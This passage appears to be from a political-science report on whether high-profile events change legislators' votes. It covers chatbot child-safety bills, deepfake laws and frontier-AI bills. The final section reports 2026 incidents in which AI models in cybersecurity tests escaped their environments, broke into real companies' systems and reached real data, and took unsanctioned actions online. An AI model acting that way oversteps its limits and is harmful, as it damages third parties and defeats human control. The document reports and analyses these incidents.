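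A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that no general-purpose chatbot could comply. For example, weight-loss tips that help most people might encourage a user's eating disorder, which the chatbot would not know about unless the user mentioned it. The coalition said companies would have to keep minors out altogether. In its letter asking for a veto, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), it also objected to definitions it considered vague and to the bill's standards for what a company should know about its users.

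Raine's parents and 153 other bereaved parents urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign AB 1064 (Common Sense Media, *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety*, 2025). Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, much as the industry coalition had argued, and promised to work on another bill the following year. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Newsom may have given in to that pressure or found the coalition's argument convincing, and his message is consistent with either explanation.

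### How California's parties voted

The official tallies name each legislator, and so make it possible to count the votes by party.

| Vote | Democrats for | Republicans for | Republicans against | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, Senate, June 3, 2025 | 27 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| SB 243, Assembly, September 10, 2025 | 55 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| AB 1064, Assembly, first vote | 58 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| AB 1064, Senate, September 2025 | 28 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
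| AB 1064, Assembly, September 11, 2025 | 56 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

No Democrat voted against either bill at any stage, so we can't tell from their votes whether the lawsuits changed anyone's mind. Like the Democrats in the gun study, many were already voting for regulation as consistently as they could.

The Senate approved the final version of SB 243 on September 11 by 33 votes to 3. The chamber has 30 Democrats, so at least three Republicans must have voted yes, compared with one in June, though the June vote was on a stricter text.

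The Assembly voted 59–1 for SB 243, but 15 of the chamber's 20 Republicans did not vote. Seven of those 15 voted against AB 1064 the next day, so they were probably not away from the capital when the Assembly voted on SB 243. A California bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A missed vote is also harder for an opponent to use in a campaign, which Kahn suspected was the reason for some missed votes in the House.

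### Republicans who changed their votes

Three Republican Assembly members, Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted against AB 1064 the first time and for it on September 11. Dixon had also opposed it in three committees. Sanchez comes from Trabuco Canyon, which is next to Raine's home city of Rancho Santa Margarita, so her vote is the closest parallel to the local exposure that Chen and Kappelman studied.

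Between the votes, the Raines sued, and the Senate narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and the most harmful behaviour, removing several provisions that opponents disliked. Either event could have led the three members to switch. Three more Republicans who had voted no the first time did not vote the second time, which the milder bill could also explain. The other six voted no again, and two Republicans who had not taken part in the first vote also voted no.

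Shannon Grove, a Republican senator, voted against SB 243 in June and for AB 1064 in September. AB 1064 was generally the stricter bill, so milder terms are a less convincing explanation for her votes. Her colleague Roger Niello voted for SB 243 in June and against AB 1064 in September, as a legislator who wanted only mild rules would do.

The votes of 2026 are more striking. That year the legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, another Democrat in the Assembly, wrote it together. According to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the bill requires companies to:

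- estimate users' ages, using a signal that an earlier California law requires
- assess the risks before releasing a companion chatbot
- notify a parent if there is a credible threat that a child will imminently self-harm
- submit to independent audits
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexual, manipulative and excessively flattering replies to children

Families could sue over several kinds of violation. These requirements go far beyond SB 243 and bring back the audits that the Assembly had removed from that bill. Maria Raine also campaigned for new rules that year. According to ArcaMax, she told a California Senate committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he had.

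The 40-seat Senate approved Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0, and the Assembly approved it by 64 to 4, sending it to Newsom. If the five Republicans who opposed SB 243 in June 2025 were all still in office, at least four of them voted for Adam's Law.

Softer terms cannot easily explain the switch from no to yes. On the 0-to-10 scale of regulation used earlier, suppose the law before SB 243 was at 2 and the June version of the bill was at 4. The dividing line was then at 3, so a senator who voted no had an ideal point below 3. Suppose also that the final, milder SB 243 moved the law to 3 and that Adam's Law is at 6. The dividing line is now at 4.5, so a senator who voted yes has an ideal point above 4.5. On a single scale, the senators who voted no and then yes must have moved toward stricter regulation. These numbers are invented, but any others lead to the same conclusion provided that Adam's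 Law is stricter than the June bill.

This is the best evidence of conversion in the chatbot votes, but it depends on whether a single scale fairly describes the bills. The June version of SB 243 limited how chatbots could reward adults as well as children, while Adam's Law is mainly about children. A Republican who had always supported rules for children but not for adults could have cast both votes without changing position. Adam's Law was also certain to pass, so some senators who disliked it may have seen no point in opposing a child-safety bill in an election year.

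Even if some senators changed their minds, the votes do not show that Raine's death was the reason. Every California legislator had heard about the case, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. By 2026 they had also seen more lawsuits and a year of growing chatbot use.

### The spread of state bills

Tulfo and Liu (2026) report in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and the use of AI in health care since 2025. More than half of those states have enacted at least one. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) puts the number of bills on chatbot safety alone at nearly 100 and criticises many of them for copying age checks and bans from social media bills.

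Tulfo and Liu say the lawsuits helped to spur this wave of bills. That is plausible, since firearm bills also increase after mass shootings. But the lawsuits made national news, so there are no unaffected states to use for comparison. Chatbots were also spreading everywhere at the same time, and legislators would have introduced some of these bills without any deaths.

Some of the bills were close to what the companies wanted. In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. They differed from the Oregon law in three main ways:

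- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude popular products from companies such as Google and Meta.
- They limited who could sue. Under the most restrictive bills, only the state's attorney general could enforce the rules.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

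Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording because companies might have to verify ages or collect more data about users to comply.

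Google favours some federal rules. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards for minors, and procedures for pausing conversations about self-harm and directing the user to help. A company can sincerely want such rules and still lobby for definitions that exclude many of its own products.

Lobbying over definitions makes a vote for a chatbot bill harder to interpret. A legislator might support an industry-backed bill because it protects children better than current law, or because passing it would reduce demand for a stricter one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which was promoting an alternative in Hawaii, warned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

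The Nebraska bill had stalled in committee by mid-March 2026, with the session due to end the next month. It had not reached a floor vote, so most of the state's legislators had taken no recorded position on it. Its failure to advance is also weak evidence of opposition to regulating chatbots, since some critics thought the bill was too lenient.

### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after the parents testified. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. A company could face criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence if its chatbot had sexually explicit conversations with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

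The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026. Senator Josh Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote.

Some senators who voted for the GUARD Act in committee had reservations about it, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the act "still needs some revisions" and criticised its ban on AI companions for minors. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, was concerned about the privacy and security risks of age verification. A yes vote in committee only sends a bill to the full chamber, so senators could support the act while hoping to change it later or expecting it to go no further.

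Cruz had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, a few days earlier with Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and Republican John Curtis. The two bills differ most in how they treat a child who lies about their age.

| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | Required | Not required |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Banned | Allowed with parental controls |
| Under 13 | No access to companions | Account managed by a parent |
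| Ages 13 to 17 | No access to companions | Parent must consent to the account |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | No |

Nhando points out that the CHATBOT Act protects only users whom a company already knows to be minors. The children in the lawsuits allegedly misstated their ages to gain access, so the act might not have covered them. Neither bill would require a company to end a conversation or alert a parent when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Both would leave stronger state laws at least partly in place.

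Companies and some digital-rights groups opposed the GUARD Act's definitions. Maddie Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the act's definition of a companion could include an airline's customer-service chatbot, because such programs respond with simulated emotion. The Chamber of Progress argued that the act could keep young people from AI tutors and language-learning tools. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, objects to mandatory age checks in general on free-speech grounds.

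The GUARD Act was still waiting for a vote by the full Senate in June 2026, and Senate leaders had set no date. As a result, 78 of the 100 senators had no recorded vote on it. Before the committee voted, Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had warned that large technology companies kept "stopping us cold in our tracks" once bills reached the floor.

### The House and Senate online-safety packages

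The House moved faster, but with a milder bill. In March 2026 its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a package of 12 children's online safety measures. The full House passed it by a large margin on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package's chatbot provisions include a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed professionals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the package "toothless".

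On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package. It would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", the main idea in the CHATBOT Act, so parents can manage their children's chatbot use. It also includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House version has no such duty of care, and the two chambers planned to start negotiating a compromise in the autumn, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

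Most members evidently want to vote for children's online safety, and the votes within each chamber were lopsided. But the differences between the two packages show that members have not agreed on what companies should have to do. Congress had the same difficulty with oil spills.

Much of this support also existed before the chatbot cases. The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, about three months before Garcia's lawsuit made Setzer's death widely known. That bill would have held social media companies responsible for harm to children, so the vote is only indirect evidence of what senators thought about chatbots. But senators who voted for it would not have needed to change their minds much to support similar rules for chatbots.

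The 91–3 vote did not produce a law either, and two years later a Senate committee approved the act again. Andrew Zack of the Family Online Safety Institute thinks narrower measures have a better chance. He points to the Take It Down Act, a law Congress passed against publishing sexual images without consent.

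## Sexual deepfakes and the votes to outlaw them

In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. Widely reported cases involving schoolgirls and the singer Taylor Swift had helped put the problem on the agenda.

A second bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of deepfakes sue. The Senate has passed it twice, the second time during an uproar over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. The House has never voted on it. These events seem to have affected when Congress acted more than what its members thought.

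### The first cases and the first bills

Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey were both 14 when fake nude images of them circulated among their classmates in the same month of 2023. Both later testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, as Ted Cruz told the Senate (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024).

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Dick Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act on January 30, according to ProPublica's *S.3696*. The bill was probably already in preparation, since it appeared within days of the images. It also built on a 2022 law that created a federal right to sue over real intimate images.

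Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act on June 18, 2024. Both bills needed two attempts.

| Bill | Introduced in the Senate | Blocked by one senator | Passed the Senate | House floor vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act, first attempt | January 30, 2024 | June 12, 2024 | July 23, 2024 | None |
| Take It Down Act, first attempt | June 18, 2024 | September 25, 2024 | December 3, 2024 | None |
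| Take It Down Act, second attempt | January 2025 | No | February 13, 2025 | 409–2, April 28, 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act, second attempt | May 21, 2025 | No | January 13, 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

### How the Take It Down Act passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, or threaten to. Social media and similar websites must remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

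Cruz first tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that passes a measure without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He had circulated the text almost two weeks earlier and said that 99 senators had no objection. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked the bill because he thought it was too broad and might lead to unintended prosecutions.

Mani, who comes from Westfield, New Jersey, said that Booker, her senator, had "failed me and my fellow victims" (Fox 2024, *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked*). Having a well-known victim in his own state was not enough to win Booker's support for that version of the bill. He became a cosponsor two months later, after negotiations extended the removal rules to more kinds of website and required sites to tell users about their rights, among other changes.

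Politics may also have played a part. The Hill's *Cruz gets heated after Booker blocks deepfake revenge porn bill* (2024) interpreted the objection as a sign that Democrats did not want to give Cruz a victory just before his re-election contest. The election was over by the time Booker signed on. Either explanation could be true without Booker having changed his mind about deepfakes, because he had called the sharing of such images "harmful and unacceptable" when he blocked the bill.

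The Senate passed the revised bill in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49 to 1 in April. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, cast the only vote against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight*.

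The full House approved the bill by 409 votes to 2 in roll call 104, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). All 202 Democrats who voted were in favour, so Clarke either voted yes this time or did not vote. The two opponents were Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie called the bill "ripe for abuse", as Caldwell (2025) reported in *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump*. President Donald Trump signed the bill on May 19.

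House leaders had brought up the bill under a procedure they use for measures they expect to win at least two-thirds of the vote. But support was unusually broad even for such a bill. On the same day, 42 Republicans voted against a bill on safety standards for lithium-ion batteries brought up under the same procedure.

### Free speech and encryption

Critics mostly objected to the act's removal rules, not to punishing people who publish the images. In December 2024, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, warned that someone could file a false complaint to get lawful material taken down (*Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes*, Congressional Record, 2024). He said the rules might also apply to services with end-to-end encryption, which cannot read their users' messages, and push them to weaken it. Wyden called these problems solvable and regretted that the sponsors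 had not solved them, but he did not object to the bill. It passed unanimously despite some disagreement, as the oil-spill law had.

House Democrats also struggled to change the bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, accused Republicans of "categorically refusing" to amend it, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025). Democrats tried and failed to use the bill to restore two FTC commissioners whom Trump had fired. The FTC's membership matters because the agency decides how to enforce the removal rules.

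Supporters, including the office of Rep. Roger Williams, replied that the act protects lawful speech and good-faith efforts to help victims. Cruz added that realistic child pornography is not protected speech. That is a good defence of the criminal penalties, but it does not address Wyden's concern about false complaints. A website with 48 hours to decide may remove a lawful image rather than risk breaking the law.

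The DEFIANCE Act avoids much of this problem because it has no removal system. Victims would have to sue the person responsible and prove their case. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, nevertheless blocked the first version in June 2024. She feared it would make platforms liable for images they hosted unknowingly and invite frivolous lawsuits.

Durbin replied in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024) that the bill created no liability for platforms. It applied only to people who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person shown had not consented. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, endorsed the bill as narrowly tailored. Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, also supports the bill and argues on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that it protects victims without endangering online speech.

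### The DEFIANCE Act before and after Grok

Six weeks after Lummis blocked the DEFIANCE Act, the Senate passed it by voice vote. The Senate had taken up the bill by unanimous consent, so Lummis could have stopped it again. The House did not vote on it, and the bill expired with that Congress.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who had been the target of sexual deepfakes, reintroduced the bill in the House in May 2025 with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. It had 12 original sponsors, six from each party. Durbin reintroduced it in the Senate the same day. The head of a group that had helped write the bill told Axios (2025) that it would probably get through the Senate "very quickly" and through the House a few months later.

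But the Senate had not voted by the end of December, when X users began using Grok to undress people in photographs. Eunews reported that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 20,000 of children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot.

On January 13, 2026, the Senate took the DEFIANCE Act out of committee and passed it by unanimous consent the same day. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar over Grok images. This is very plausible, because the bill had spent almost eight months in committee. But the Senate had passed the first version in less than six months without any such episode. The uproar probably brought the second vote forward, but it can't explain why the Senate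 supported the idea.

The version that passed in 2026 would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, requested and received one, or kept one in order to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits.

The House seemed ready to follow. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". By July the bill had nearly 60 cosponsors in the House. Some may have joined because of Grok, though bills often gain cosponsors over time anyway.

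In July, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, a victory. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarised their account. The four were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so their explanation may be one-sided. But Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important while confirming that his committee had no plans to act on it. Lee also said that concern about who gets credit should not prevent a vote.

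The celebrity Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote on the DEFIANCE Act. In early December the bill was still "held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

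### The European ban on nudification tools

The Grok episode had a clearer effect on the content of European law. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had published a package to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The package did not include a ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. After the Grok images spread, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) began to push for one.

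Even then, the MEPs leading work on the package left the ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. One question was whether broader legal provisions already covered the tools. On March 11, 2026, the Commission confirmed that existing law did not ban AI systems capable of making such images. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the ban to this admission, but the Council, which represents national governments, had added a ban to its position the day before. France and Spain had championed the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the package without it.

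| Vote on the package | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parliamentary committees, March 18, 2026 | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Parliament's negotiating position, March 26, 2026 | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Parliament's final approval, June 16, 2026 | 423 | 57 | 174 |

These tallies are weak evidence of how many MEPs wanted the ban. The package also postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, some of them until August 2028, so an MEP could vote for it mainly to reduce regulation. The ban was in both texts that the full Parliament voted on, so the increase in abstentions probably had more to do with other parts of the deal. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) describes the ban as one of the most widely supported measures in the package.

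The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards. In June, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named an authority to enforce it.

The UK government had decided to act before the uproar. It announced a ban on nudification tools on December 18, 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025). After the Grok images spread, ministers told Parliament that they would put the ban in the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already under debate. They also brought a separate offence of creating such images into force on February 6. The bill became law on April 29, 2026.

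### Changed positions or faster votes

The American votes offer little evidence that anyone changed position. Of the floor votes on the two bills, only the 409–2 vote in the House recorded members' names, and there was no earlier vote on the same question to compare it with. If Cruz's count was right, 99 senators were willing to let the Take It Down Act pass within about three months of its introduction, so there was almost no one left in the Senate to persuade.

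In 2024, senators objected mostly to wording. On March 6, weeks after the Swift images, one senator blocked the SHIELD Act, a related bill on intimate images. The Senate passed it in July, after changes that Cruz said Booker had requested. Lummis, who had worried about the burden on platforms when she blocked the DEFIANCE Act, later cosponsored the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove images.

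In the House, leaders' choices seem to have mattered more than new events. The Take It Down Act, which First Lady Melania Trump supported, passed more than a year after the Swift images and before the uproar over Grok. The DEFIANCE Act had a much larger and more recent scandal behind it, but its best-known sponsor was a Democrat whom Republican leaders had reason not to help. The bills also differ in substance, and some Republicans may dislike creating a new right to sue. Still, Republicans controlled the House throughout and scheduled a vote only on the bill their own party could claim credit for.

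Agreement on sexual deepfakes was easy partly because legislators could name victims from their own states. Durbin described an Illinois high school where at least 22 students had discovered deepfakes of themselves. Some legislators were victims too, and Kingdon had noted the influence of such personal experience. Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, said in October 2026 that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 MEPs (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps*, 2026).

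Publishing sexual deepfakes also resembled sharing real intimate images, which most legislators already condemned, so they could oppose it without forming a new opinion. By Cruz's count, 21 states had made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime by September 2024.

Few organisations defended the status quo. Technology companies were among more than 185 organisations that asked House leaders to pass the Take It Down Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová said the European ban would cost most AI companies very little because they already block such images. Chatbot bills also passed by near-unanimous votes, but trade groups fought over their definitions because the bills could affect popular products.

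## AI systems that broke into real networks in 2026 and the bills on advanced AI

Members of Congress largely agreed on rules for sexual deepfakes but have struggled to agree on rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Members responded with letters, bills and negotiations. Neither chamber voted on a bill to regulate frontier models before leaving for the November elections, so there is no roll call to test whether the break-ins changed members' minds.

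### The break-ins

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

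Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems. Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that in separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI models took unsanctioned action on the internet, some of it directed at real people.

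The break-ins roughly fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, but mainly because they showed that greater harm was possible. The known damage was to data and computer systems, and the victims were companies with no particular connection. No group of legislators had constituents who were clearly hit harder than others. In these respects, the break-ins were more like the Three Mile Island accident than a mass shooting or an oil spill.

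The incidents also had more than one plausible explanation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In its September assessment it partly reversed that judgement, concluding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

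The two explanations support different laws. If the main problem was a misconfigured test, better security at the companies and their contractors might be enough. If it was the models' behaviour, the case for government checks before release is stronger. This fits Birkland's later view that events often produce several explanations.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other instead of acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

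Coxon's resignation was a warning that revealed what some researchers feared, but it didn't damage anyone's systems or disclose a new incident. Any increase in attention after September 8 could therefore be a response to the warning, to the break-ins, or to both.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Harm |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Harm |
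| Late July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Response in Congress |
| August 3 | A House committee asks OpenAI for a briefing | Response in Congress |
| August 5 | Meta confirms a break-in | Harm |
| August 10 | House Democrats ask for public hearings | Response in Congress |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns | Warning |
| September 16 | 107 House Democrats ask for votes on AI safeguards | Response in Congress |
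| September 29 | Ted Cruz blocks a Senate AI safety bill | Response in Congress |

The break-ins did prompt some action on their own. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system, and fine the company up to $20 million a day if it refused. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The letter cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as evidence of the danger (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

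But Casar and his colleagues were in the minority party, so they could not call a hearing themselves. On September 2, after Congress returned from its August recess, House Republicans were still playing down the chances of any work on AI, according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026).

Interest rose sharply after Coxon's posts. Within three days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, credits Coxon with prompting these calls. Members' letters also drew more signatures. In August, 29 members signed a letter asking OpenAI about its break-in, and in September 107 signed the letter asking for votes on AI safeguards. This comparison is rough because the letters made different requests.

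The warning therefore seems to have drawn more attention in Congress than the break-ins. The timing also favours the warning, because Congress was away for most of August. But the break-ins may have made the warning easier to believe, and Kingdon thought an event needs that kind of accompaniment. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, described the Hugging Face break-in when he pressed for AI votes on September 17.

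Legislators could dismiss a prediction more easily than a documented break-in. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually hurt a person's credibility. The same member still supported a select committee on AI, partly to avoid devoting staff time to the subject, so support for action on AI after a warning does not necessarily show that the warning was persuasive.

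### Earlier votes on AI rules

The best-known Senate vote on AI regulation before the break-ins was on July 1, 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*.

The 99 included Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, who accepted defeat and voted against his own plan (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). As with the unanimous votes on the oil-spill law, the tally hid disagreement, so it doesn't show that almost every senator already wanted states to regulate AI.

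Cruz had tried to save the moratorium by negotiating exceptions with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. PBS reported that the exceptions would have covered child safety and a Tennessee law against imitating artists' voices with AI. Blackburn backed out, and Cruz said the compromise could otherwise have "passed easily". That was the losing side's estimate, but some of the 99 senators probably would have accepted a moratorium with exceptions. The vote is therefore a poor baseline for measuring whether senators changed their minds after the break-ins.

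Harms from chatbots were already part of this debate. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, wrote a letter against the moratorium, arguing that it would let companies sell products that encouraged suicide.

The states also passed their first laws on frontier models before the break-ins. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Democrats held majorities in both legislatures, so the laws' passage does not show that Republicans supported them. But lawmakers had a model for regulation before the public knew of any of the 2026 incidents.

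### Bills that would override state laws

Federal proposals were also ready before the break-ins. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

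In return, the draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

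Some AI safety advocacy groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum and prevent states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to preemption. Supporters argue that a single federal standard would be easier to implement than a collection of state laws. People who want strict rules for frontier models can therefore disagree about this bill.

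Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also had a plan ready when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. That same day he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The act would require the government to test frontier models before companies deploy them, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), from Warner's office, describes the act as part of a wider package that also covered competition, energy use and preparing workers for economic change. As with the House oil-spill bill and the *Exxon Valdez*, the proposal came first and its supporters gained a new argument from the event.

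After Coxon resigned, attention turned to a bill that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises what two Senate aides and other sources told Reuters about the draft:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
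- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. They had not published a text by mid-September.

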